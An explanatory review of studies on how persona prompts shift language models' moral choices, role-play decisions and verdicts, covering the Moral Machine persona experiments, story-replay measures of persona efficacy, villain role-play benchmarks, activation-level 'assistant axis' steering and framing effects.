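*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) generated 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas and put them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model answered with no persona and then as 14 personas in seven opposed pairs: older and younger, male and female, more and less educated, higher and lower income, conservative and progressive, very religious and non-religious, Western and Eastern. The prompt named a single trait, such as "You are a conservative person", and told the model to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. Because 463,675 Moral Machine participants had also described themselves in a survey, the study could compare most personas with people who shared the trait. For the Western and Eastern personas, it combined results by country.

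To measure how far apart two personas are, they took the difference between their AMCEs on each of the nine preferences:

distance = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₉ − *b*₉)²],

where *a* and *b* are the AMCEs of the two personas. Here is the calculation for three preferences, with invented values:

| Preference | Conservative persona | Progressive persona | Difference | Difference squared |
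|---|---|---|---|---|
| More characters over fewer | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Young over elderly | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.0016 |
| High status over low status | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |

The squares add up to 0.168, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.41. Nearly all of it comes from social status, where the preference reverses. The distance alone wouldn't show this, because moderate shifts on all three preferences could produce the same number.

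Among people, choices differed most between age groups and between men and women, while conservatives and progressives chose much alike. GPT-4o's choices differed most between the two political personas, with a distance of 0.48. The conservative persona favoured people of higher social status, while the progressive persona favoured those of lower status, reversing the model's default. No human subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences. GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's choices also changed a lot with the persona's politics, but they changed more than GPT-4o's with the other traits too.

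Some of the models' movement may be noise, because random error tends to increase a distance and the models answered far fewer dilemmas than people did. But GPT-4o answered about as many dilemmas for every persona, so noise can't explain why politics stands out.

### Does a matching persona help?

If personas work as intended, a model playing a woman should choose more like women than the model's default does. Kim and colleagues calculated the distance between each persona's AMCEs and those of the matching human subgroup. Smaller numbers mean a closer match:

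| Model | Distance from people with no persona | Average distance over the 14 personas | Personas with a smaller distance than the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.869 | 6 of 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.015 | 0.893 | 13 of 14 |
| Llama 2 | 1.225 | 1.223 | 7 of 14 |

Personas improved the match almost every time for GPT-3.5 but only about half the time for the other two models. GPT-4o was furthest from its human counterparts when it played a progressive, with a distance of 1.160.

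The comparison is imperfect because the paper appears to measure the default against all participants rather than against each subgroup. The human subgroups differ little from one another, so using each subgroup instead would probably change the numbers only slightly, but some of the gaps are also slight. GPT-4o's low-income persona, for example, beat the default by 0.005.

Llama 2's results are also hard to interpret because it often refused to choose. Without a persona, it picked a side in 93% of dilemmas, compared with 36% as a progressive and 7% as a conservative. The results for its political personas may therefore differ partly because it answered different dilemmas under each one.

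### Do newer models still move?

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2023. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all from late 2025. The models chose which of two groups to save from death, such as three men or five women. In one part of the experiment, the prompt also made the model a member of one of the groups. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness.

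On average, the persona changed a group's choice share by 19 percentage points. The change was statistically significant in 80% of cases, and it nearly always favoured the persona's own group. Grok without reasoning showed no clear preference between men and women by default. It still showed none when told that it was male, but it saved the women 99% of the time when told that it was female.

GPT-5.2 was much less affected. Blandfort and colleagues tried six other kinds of cue, such as emotional appeals and survey results, and the average shift over all seven was 7 points for GPT-5.2 and 22 for DeepSeek. Reasoning weakened the effects of role-play, emotional appeals and the user's stated preference by 65% on average.

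A questionnaire study suggests that personas change different models' answers by similar amounts. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 100 personas to 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models rated 30 statements and considerations about right and wrong from 0 to 5, ten times for each persona. The standard deviation between personas was typically 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the model. When the same persona answered again, it was about 0.3 for Grok 4 and only 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the low temperature used, 0.1, changing the persona affected the ratings far more than running the same prompt again.

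Personas also affect how models from 2026 respond outside moral dilemmas. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged a home assistant while playing users who cared most about either comfort or keeping running time short. In both home tasks, the assistant satisfied the comfort-first users more often than the others, whichever model played them.

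Newer models still change their answers with the persona, though some much less than others. But these studies didn't compare political personas with matching groups of people, so we don't know whether current models still exaggerate political differences in the Moral Machine.

### Six traits at once

The personas in the Moral Machine study had one trait each, while those in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined six: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers drew 500 personas at random from the possible combinations and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Under each persona, the models rated who was in the wrong in 131 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", on a scale from 1 (the person telling the story) to 5 (the others).

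Ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Personas on the libertarian left blamed the storyteller least and those on the authoritarian right most. Social class had no significant effect. These findings held for three of the models but not for Qwen3, which more often blamed the other people in the story.

The researchers chose dilemmas that people rated, on average, at exactly 3, the neutral score. GPT-4o's average rating was below 3 for every group of personas, so the persona affected how much the model blamed the storyteller but didn't remove its overall tendency to do so. The Reddit data doesn't include voters' demographics, so nobody can check whether the differences between personas match those between real groups.

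Liu and colleagues then had personas who disagreed debate each other for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian personas took longer and agreed less often. A persona's politics affected both its initial position and how readily it settled a disagreement.

### A flood warning and a protest

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) gave personas four decisions: whether to evacuate before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a political opponent, and whether to train as an astronaut rather than a plumber. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote 100 personas for each gender, ethnic group and political position, then made each persona's decision.

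Choices differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 12 combinations of situation and trait. On average, the groups most and least likely to choose an option were 55 percentage points apart. All 100 Black personas chose to join the protest, compared with one of the 100 Asian personas. Of the 200 conservative or very conservative personas, 198 chose to train as plumbers.

When the researchers instead described a choice and asked GPT-4o which group the person who made it most likely belonged to, its answers were significantly biased in only one of the 12 combinations. A model can therefore show little bias when asked directly about groups, yet make very different choices when it plays their members.

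The kind of trait mattered as well:

| Trait that defines the personas | Evacuate | Join the protest | Become an astronaut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| Race or ethnicity | 74% | 73% | 80% |
| Political ideology | 39% | 55% | 32% |

These figures can't all describe the same public, because everyone has a gender, an ethnicity and some political outlook. The personas were spread evenly over the groups, which doesn't match any real population, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Mentioning politics seems to have made the model less likely to choose evacuation or the more prestigious job.

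The differences between groups tended to go in the right direction. The researchers derived six predictions from studies of real behaviour, such as that women evacuate more than men, and GPT-4o's personas matched all six. They describe the model's differences as amplified, but say they couldn't compare sizes directly because the situations in those studies were too different. Even so, it is hard to believe that any real protest would divide people by 99 points.

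The way GPT-4o wrote the personas probably made the differences larger. For the flood scenario, the researchers asked it to describe how likely the person would be to evacuate, so the persona could already contain much of the decision, just as a character's motive revealed the answer in the LifeChoice benchmark. The flood differences by gender and ethnicity disappeared when the researchers used only a name and a trait, or a biography written without the flood in mind. Political differences didn't follow such a clear pattern.

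### How much a person's traits explain

By early 2024, evidence already suggested that demographic personas should have only a modest effect. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined datasets of people's subjective judgements about texts, such as how offensive a comment was. In most of the datasets, demographic, social and behavioural traits explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements.

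Even a clear difference between groups can explain little of the variation in individual choices. Suppose 65% of older people and 35% of an equal number of younger people would sell the bakery. The overall share is 50%, so the variance of individual choices is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share is 0.15 from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.15² = 0.0225. Age therefore explains 0.0225/0.25, or 9%, of the variation, even though the groups are 30 points apart.

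Personas gave the models a small but real improvement in predicting people's judgements. Hu and Collier report that, in the most favourable case, a model with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variation that a statistical model trained on the human answers could explain. The model used the personas' traits fairly well, but those traits held little information about people's judgements.

Suchecki and Florès measured how much variation personas produce in newer models. Their synthetic respondents had detailed profiles, including personal values, which explained 19% of the variation in people's answers to 15 attitude questions. The last column below shows how far apart two equal groups would be on a yes-or-no question if their membership explained that much:

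| Who answered | Variation explained by the profile, as a share of all human variation | Equivalent split between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 72% and 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 84% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 89% and 11% |

The models relied most on whichever part of the profile was closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential trait, the second most influential became the main influence in 13 of the 15 questions. People's answers depended on many more things, including ones that no profile recorded.

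People who share a profile disagree with one another much more than personas with the same profile do. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two GPT-6-sol personas with the same profile.

### A stereotype or an instruction?

The large shifts may show that models exaggerate stereotypes. A model learns about conservatives partly from what people write about them, and people rarely write about the many decisions on which conservatives and progressives agree. The model may therefore connect political views to choices that have little to do with them, such as whom a car should spare.

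But the model may also be doing what the prompt asks. Telling it only that it is a conservative person suggests that being conservative matters to the answer. An actor given the same one-line description would probably emphasize the character's politics too. Moral Machine participants had no such instruction and answered as themselves, with their politics being one fact about them among many.

There is good evidence that models treat a named trait as an instruction. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), three models filled in a personality questionnaire after a prompt told them to be high or low on one trait, and their scores always moved in the requested direction. The paper calls this "legibility, not fidelity", because following a label doesn't show that the model has reproduced how traits combine in real people. The contradictory evacuation rates also fit this explanation, since merely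 mentioning politics made a large difference.

Singling out one trait doesn't fully explain the effect, because it persists in fuller descriptions. Ideology was still among the strongest influences when Liu and colleagues mentioned five other traits, and detailed profiles determined the models' answers much more than they determined people's. A model might treat every listed trait as important, in which case the exaggeration would affect any persona prompt, not just those with a single trait.

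Grok's response to gender is also hard to explain as following instructions. If it took "you are female" as an instruction to favour women, "you are male" should have made it favour men. Party labels can have uneven effects too. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) swapped the labels "Democrat" and "Republican", kept each persona's other details the same, and measured how much Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its views of the opposing party. The swap made a difference of 0.38 points for personas with a typical Democrat's demographics. For those with a typical Republican's, the difference was only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance.

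The clearest evidence of learned associations comes from choices that the trait shouldn't affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a user's appetite for risk, and the model's choice between a bright orange and a grey phone case also changed. In many cases the choice still changed when the prompt said that the user had no colour preference. A guess would be more reasonable if the prompt didn't mention colour. Across 477 test cases with five open models, changing one trait moved an unrelated choice by more than 15 points in 38 to 76% of cases, even though the prompt said that the user had no preference. When the prompt stated a definite preference instead, this happened in less than 4% of cases.

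A model that only followed instructions would have followed both kinds of statement. The result also means a persona experiment may change more than the researcher intended. In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels on the funds changed the apparent effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points, even when the models correctly reported that the user had no colour preference.

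Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Whichever matters more, the size of a shift is weak evidence that a persona is realistic. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed 57 attributes one at a time in small open models, before and after further training. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened most persona effects but weakened those of gender. In a separate comparison with human surveys, the version that responded more strongly to personas sometimes matched people less well. Adjusting the temperature mostly fixed this, except where the model had the groups in the wrong order. An exaggerated difference may therefore be easier to correct than one in the wrong direction.

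Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people the same one-line personas and asking them to choose as those characters would. If people playing a progressive also started saving lower-status pedestrians, GPT-4o's reversal would look like ordinary role-play. If they didn't, there would be a much stronger case that the reversal reflects an exaggerated stereotype.

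## Removing the persona to see what the model does by default

Swapping personas shows how far a model's choices can move, but not how often a character does what the model would have done anyway. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *ANIMASK* by having models act out long stories, then replaying each important decision without the character's persona.

### Forty stories stopped partway

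The researchers chose stories that none of the models appeared to know: 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. This largely avoids LifeChoice's problem with memorized plots. They stopped each story between 56% and 70% of the way through and held back the rest.

A model used the text before that point to write a persona for each main character, covering values, habits, relationships, secrets, memories and goals. One of six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen3.7-Plus) then played all the main characters. Another model decided who acted next and what resulted from each action, but nothing steered the plot. A replay ended when the characters settled the central conflict or their own goals, two rounds in a row changed nothing important, or the replay ran out of rounds.

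A model might drift out of character, so the researchers interviewed every character at five points in the story. They asked about the character's knowledge, relationships, traits and values, and kept the answers out of the story. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took off points for anything that contradicted the persona. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically didn't fall as the story went on. Of the 3,846 decisions, the main results cover 2,824 made by characters who passed this check.

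### One decision, with and without the persona

The judge listed the decisions that had real consequences. For each one, the researchers replaced the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the model choose again. The character kept its name, location and factual memories, and the model could still read the story so far.

The judge then placed both actions on a five-step scale of forcefulness:

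1. Yield: back down or comply.
2. Hold: wait, keep to routine or avoid acting.
3. Press: pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
4. Oppose: openly refuse, accuse or challenge someone.
5. Cross: cross a line, for example through force, threats, theft or deception.

Separately, the judge read the persona and the situation without seeing what the character did. It named the level this character would most likely choose, and could add a neighbouring level if the persona clearly supported that too. These one or two levels are the supported set, which gives two measures:

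- **Adherence** is the share of decisions in which the character's action falls in the supported set.
- **Efficacy** is the share in which the action falls in the supported set and its level differs from that of the action without the persona.

In one story, Lady Isolde Varne orders two restorers, Caspar and Nell, to wait in separate rooms of her manor. Caspar's persona puts loyalty to a companion above his own comfort, so the judge expected him to oppose her. The first row below shows what happened when GPT-5.5 played him. The other three rows are invented to show the remaining classes.

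| Caspar with his persona | Caspar without it | Class | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses (oppose) | Heads for his room, looking for exits (press) | Adherent and effective | Adherence and efficacy |
| Refuses (oppose) | Refuses (oppose) | Adherent but empty | Adherence only |
| Heads for his room (press) | Heads for his room (press) | Overridden | Neither measure |
| Waits in the corridor (hold) | Heads for his room (press) | Neither | Neither measure |

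### The default was usually in character already

| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default in the supported set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 72% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 74% |

About three-quarters of the time, the model without the persona did something the persona would have supported. High adherence to a persona is therefore weak evidence that the persona controls what a character does.

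Part of this overlap comes from the coarse scale. The judge expected characters to press in 53% of decisions, so always choosing to press would be in character more than half the time. Very different plans can also fall at the same level. Ines could press by negotiating a higher price for the bakery or by asking her employees to buy it, and if adding the persona switched her choice from one to the other, the change would add nothing to efficacy.

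Efficacy also misses any influence the persona had earlier in the story. By the time Isolde gives her order, Caspar has been acting in character for many rounds, so a model can infer a good deal about him from the transcript. Zhang and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the share of decisions the persona changed lies between efficacy and adherence, which for GPT-5.5 is between 17% and 86%. Even the lower figure may include chance differences, because the models ran at temperature 0.7 and could have chosen differently on a second run with the persona still in place.

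### Is the default more cautious?

Without the persona, the models seem somewhat more cautious than the characters. They chose a milder action than expected in about one decision in six and a more forceful one in about one in ten. Restoring the persona made their actions more forceful by 0.12 to 0.23 of a step on average, except with Gemini, where the difference was only 0.03.

The results for each expected level are less one-sided. The last column below follows from the two before it.

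| Expected level | Match without persona | Match with persona | Milder with persona | More forceful with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 59% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 66% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 80% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 70% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 66% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The models seem to have made extreme characters more moderate in both directions. Characters the judge expected to cross a line did something milder 20% of the time, and those it expected to yield did something more forceful 33% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take the 20% as a sign that the model limits how far a character will go. But crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any mismatch there has to be milder, just as any mismatch at the bottom has to be more forceful. Weighted by how common each level is, about 7% of all actions were milder than expected and about 10% were more forceful.

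Errors by the judge would produce the same pattern, because a character will look softened if the judge wrongly expected it to cross a line. To check for such errors, the researchers labelled 300 of the decisions themselves. The judge's agreement with their majority on which level to expect was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.51, so the judge did as well as they did on a question that often has no clear answer.

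### Stories that never finish

Of the 40 originals, 39 resolved their central tension. On the same scale, only 44 of the 240 replays (18%) resolved it fully or came close. On a separate measure, only 7 of the replays ended with a goal achieved.

In one script, a man offers a secretary a deal that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later they are engaged. With all six models, the secretary neither accepted nor refused. About half the replays (118) ended in a standstill like this, and another 102 ran out of rounds while the story was still developing.

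GPT-5.5 also replayed all 40 stories with no personas from the start. The central tension ended up even further from a resolution, so the personas weren't what kept it unresolved.

The originals are a demanding standard, though, because an author plans a plot to reach an ending, while these characters didn't know they were in a story that needed one. People improvising the same roles might also stall, but the study didn't include such a group. The prompt may also have contributed, since its instructions allowed caution, hesitation and waiting and prohibited adding drama for its own sake. Every replay used this prompt, so we can't tell how much of the stalling it caused.

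### Why interviews didn't predict decisions

Isolde's persona places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she said so in every interview and scored 100 for her traits. But she backed off at a point where her persona supported a forceful action. Claude also backed off there without the persona, which makes this a real example of an overridden decision.

More generally, characters with better interview scores didn't have higher efficacy. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating each choice as the product of two weights:

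probability of an action ∝ (the persona's support for it) × (the model's willingness to produce it).

Suppose Isolde's persona favors a threat over a polite request by 4 to 1, but without the persona the model is four times as likely to write the request as the threat. The weights are 4 × 1 for the threat and 1 × 4 for the request, so she makes the threat half the time. In an interview, the model only has to describe what she would do. If it is equally likely by default to describe either action, then 80% of the time she will say that she would make the threat.

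The correlation is also weak for two more mundane reasons. Most interview scores were near the maximum, which leaves little variation to compare with efficacy. Efficacy also depends on how much the character differs from the model's default behavior. A patient, cooperative character could score 100 in every interview and still have an efficacy near zero, because the model behaves patiently and cooperatively anyway.

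### Playing villains

If models' defaults limit their characters, villains should be among the hardest to play. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of 800 fictional characters at four moral levels. Models read a character's profile and a scene, then continued the scene in character. A judge model deducted 1 to 5 points for each inconsistency, and the researchers calculated

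score = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the total deducted, *M* is the largest single deduction and *T* is how many times the character speaks. A character who speaks five times and loses 3 points for one slip and 1 for another scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.75 = 3.45.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
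| Villains | 2.62 |

The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, about as much as one more deducted point lowers a score. Most of that gap is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models seem to have more trouble with selfishness than with malice. Models often failed by replacing scheming with open hostility. Given two manipulative fantasy rulers trying to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats.

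*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models' choices rather than their acting. The researchers gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a value assigned to the role conflicts with a conventional moral value. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the role's value least often, in 13% of its choices, and GPT-4.1 most often, in 59%. Twelve of the models followed it less than half the time. Results were much the same for harder and easier dilemmas.

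Most of these roles, however, are ordinary people rather than villains. GPT-4o gave each of them a value that opposes conventional morality. One is a community leader who holds her neighbourhood together but whose assigned value is to put personal gain above the community. A model that has her protect the community goes against the assigned value but follows the rest of her description. Low scores may therefore partly reflect contradictions in the role descriptions. The published example also lists the conventional choice first, so a tendency to pick the first option could make a model look more moral than it is.

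### Does safety training explain the loss?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and avoid harm, and some of their results fit this explanation. Hypocrisy and deceit, which honesty training should discourage, drew the largest average penalties among the traits typical of villains. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top of a general chatbot ranking but 16th of 18 at playing villains. In RoleCDE, newer models also followed the role's value less often than older ones from the same developers. GPT-5.1 followed it 25% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek V3.2 followed it 23% of the time, compared with 51% for V3.

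Other results don't fit so well. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 played villains worse than any of the Claude models, and Yi and colleagues don't measure how much safety training each model received. Villains described as loyal drew larger penalties than those described as cruel (3.74 versus 3.33), although safety training gives a model no reason to avoid loyalty. Replacing deceit with threats is also odd for a model that is avoiding harm, unless its training discouraged deceit more strongly. In the story replays, Claude Sonnet 5 crossed a line in 79% of the decisions where the judge expected it, about the same as Gemini and Kimi and more than GPT-5.5 (64%).

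Training can change these choices. After Lai and colleagues trained two small models on answers that followed the role's value, the models followed it more often on the benchmark, and most measures of their general ability changed only slightly. But this doesn't show which earlier training made them reluctant. To test whether safety training did, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it. Cheung and colleagues made this kind of comparison for assistant training and omission bias, but neither study of villains includes one.

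A broader explanation is that models bring the habits of a helpful assistant to every role. This would explain why egoists are almost as hard to play as villains. It would also explain a problem with characters who aren't immoral. Developers often test a chatbot by having a model play a customer. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that these simulated customers keep cooperating where real ones get confused, lose trust and leave. Giving up on a chatbot harms nobody, so safety training is unlikely to be the reason a model doesn't do it.

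### The assistant persona inside the model

A model's default is a kind of character, and researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they answered the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and again in their default character. They averaged the activations for each role to get one point per role, then looked for the direction along which the points differed most.

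In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end. The researchers then defined the assistant axis as

assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles.

They could also steer a model along this axis by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations. When asked to play an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally said it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but when steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama 3.3 70B, playing a violent eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses. When steered towards the assistant, it instead suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

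Lu and colleagues made the eco-extremist milder by shifting the model internally towards the assistant, without changing the prompt. The change resembles the softening in the story replays, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure activations and used different models, so it doesn't show that the same shift happened to Isolde. Lu and colleagues also didn't test frontier models or models that reason before answering.

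When Lu and colleagues steered two pretrained models along the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Much of the assistant's personality therefore seems to come from human characters in the pretraining text, which later training, including safety training, selects and builds on.

The default can also shift during a conversation. Models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or editing, but moved away from it when users shared emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. A model without a persona may therefore behave differently during a tense story than in an ordinary chat. That could be one reason the models so often crossed a line even without the persona.

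A character's position on the axis does little to predict what it will choose. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Steering has a similar limit. When Jeong and colleagues steered a small Qwen model towards the role of a user, it predicted that the user would give up in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it got no better at predicting when. Strong steering also exaggerated users' behaviour and could blur the differences between them.

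*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that one fixed set of preferences influences every persona. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks as the default assistant, then found a direction in its activations that predicted which tasks it preferred. They applied the same direction to an evil persona, whose preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). If the direction captured only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have matched the evil persona's preferences about as poorly as the assistant's own preferences did. Instead, the predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at 0.24. The model seems to represent a task as attractive in partly the same way under both personas, even though the personas favour different tasks.

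However, some of the assistant's habits carry over into personas. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a small Gemma model into thousands of features and tested what each one did. One feature, which made the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the default assistant and from all four personas they tried, including a dog. Features like this were almost entirely inactive when the model wrote a story about a character instead of speaking as one. Zhang and colleagues had models speak and act as each character, so the same models might produce a bolder Isolde if they narrated her scenes in the third person.

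## Changing the story, the role and the setting

Switching from speaking as Isolde to narrating her scenes would leave her persona and her options the same. Researchers test changes like this by rewriting what surrounds a decision. In the bakery dilemma, four of them would look like this:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | "You are Ines. Do you sell?" | "Ines owns a bakery. Does she sell?" |
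| Whether the model advises or acts | "Ines wants your advice. Should she sell?" | "You manage Ines's email. Accept the offer or decline it." |
| The kind of situation | A hotel group wants a bakery in a port town. | A mining company wants a repair shop on a space station. |
| The task around the question | "Does Ines sell?" | "You are writing a news article about Ines. To finish it, decide whether she sells." |

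A reasonable chooser could give different answers to the two versions in some of these pairs. An assistant might advise Ines to sell but refuse to accept the offer for her, because that would be making the decision for her. Moving the story to a space station should make no difference if the debts, the two employees and the unfinished degree stay the same. In general, a change ought to matter if it alters the consequences, what the chooser knows, what the chooser is responsible for or what the question asks. If it alters none of these, a different answer is a framing effect.

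A framing effect shows that a model is inconsistent, but people's choices also depend on framing, so it doesn't show that the model is less human. To test whether it is, researchers would have to make the same change for people, and most haven't.

### Who is speaking

Liu and colleagues, who had personas judge disputes from Reddit, also asked two models to judge as one of the people involved. A score of 1 means the storyteller is to blame, and 5 means the others are.

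| The model judges as | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| The storyteller | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| An outsider | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The storyteller's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever side they were playing. Who is in the wrong shouldn't depend on who answers, but people often favour their own side too. Liu and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so we don't know whether a swing of about 1.5 points is larger or smaller than people would show.

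*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) offers a partial comparison with people. Models judged whether an argument would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion. When they took the role of an observer instead of the poster, every model became more resistant to persuasion and missed real changes of mind far more often than it predicted false ones. According to the paper, this is the opposite of a well-established pattern in human communication. This is some evidence that models differ from people, though the human pattern comes from earlier research.

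Third-person wording also seems to make models easier to steer. In the high-stakes dilemmas of *CLASH* (2025), models mostly followed a specified value more closely when questions were in the third person. One exception was choosing safety over self-esteem, perhaps because training already emphasizes safety. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) gave models a moral outlook and measured how far their political answers moved. With a utilitarian outlook, the average shift was 3.67 in the first person and 5.37 in the third. These results fit the idea that a narrated Isolde would be bolder, but both studies compare models only with themselves, and neither has them act out a story.

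Changing the person can also change the question. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used short scenes from a study of politeness. In one, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model learns the expert's honest opinion, from 1 to 5 stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". There were three versions:

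| Person | Who tasted the cake | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First | The user | What should I say? |
| Second | The model | What would you say? |
| Third | A named expert | What would the expert be most likely to say? |

These are requests for advice, a choice and a prediction. Someone could reasonably recommend honesty while predicting that most experts would choose kindness, so different answers aren't necessarily inconsistent.

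Murthy and colleagues explain the replies with a formula that gives each one a value:

value = *a* × (how well it conveys the true opinion) + *b* × (how good it makes the baker feel) + *c* × (how well it projects the speaker's intended image).

The higher a reply's value, the more likely the speaker is to choose it. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* and the intended image are all estimated from the replies. The intended image ranges from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

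The main results average over the three versions, so they don't show how much the person mattered. They do show the effect of telling the speaker to be informative, kind or both, the same three goals that people in the original study received. People's intended image was 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind. The models shifted much further, but they received each goal twice, in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and in the question, which may explain some of the difference.

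### Judging, advising and acting

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how easily verdicts change on 2,939 disputes from the same Reddit forum. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each dispute, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs didn't all agree) | 8.3% |
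| A small, irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Still in the first person, but without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

The researchers call both retellings point-of-view changes. But the narrator was already "I" in the original posts, so the 21.3% for the first-person version must come from other changes, such as dropping the forum's language and asking "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. The figure for the third-person version was only 6 points higher. A model that recognizes a post from this forum may draw on the forum's past verdicts, most of which favour the narrator.

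In another set of rewrites, the researchers added a sentence that could count as evidence, such as the narrator admitting to having reacted this way before. This should matter at least a little, but it changed only 10.8% of the models' verdicts. Retelling the same facts changed more verdicts than adding weak new evidence did.

The last row of the table comes from a smaller sample in which the models were given only the dispute, with no instructions. They responded more like advisers than judges, often giving no verdict and putting the fault on the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%. Some of this is reasonable, because a friend who hears about a quarrel doesn't usually give a verdict. The 55% is also partly measurement error, because another model had to turn the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same job agreed only 66% of the time. No human sample judged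 the rewritten disputes, so the study can't show whether people's verdicts are any steadier.

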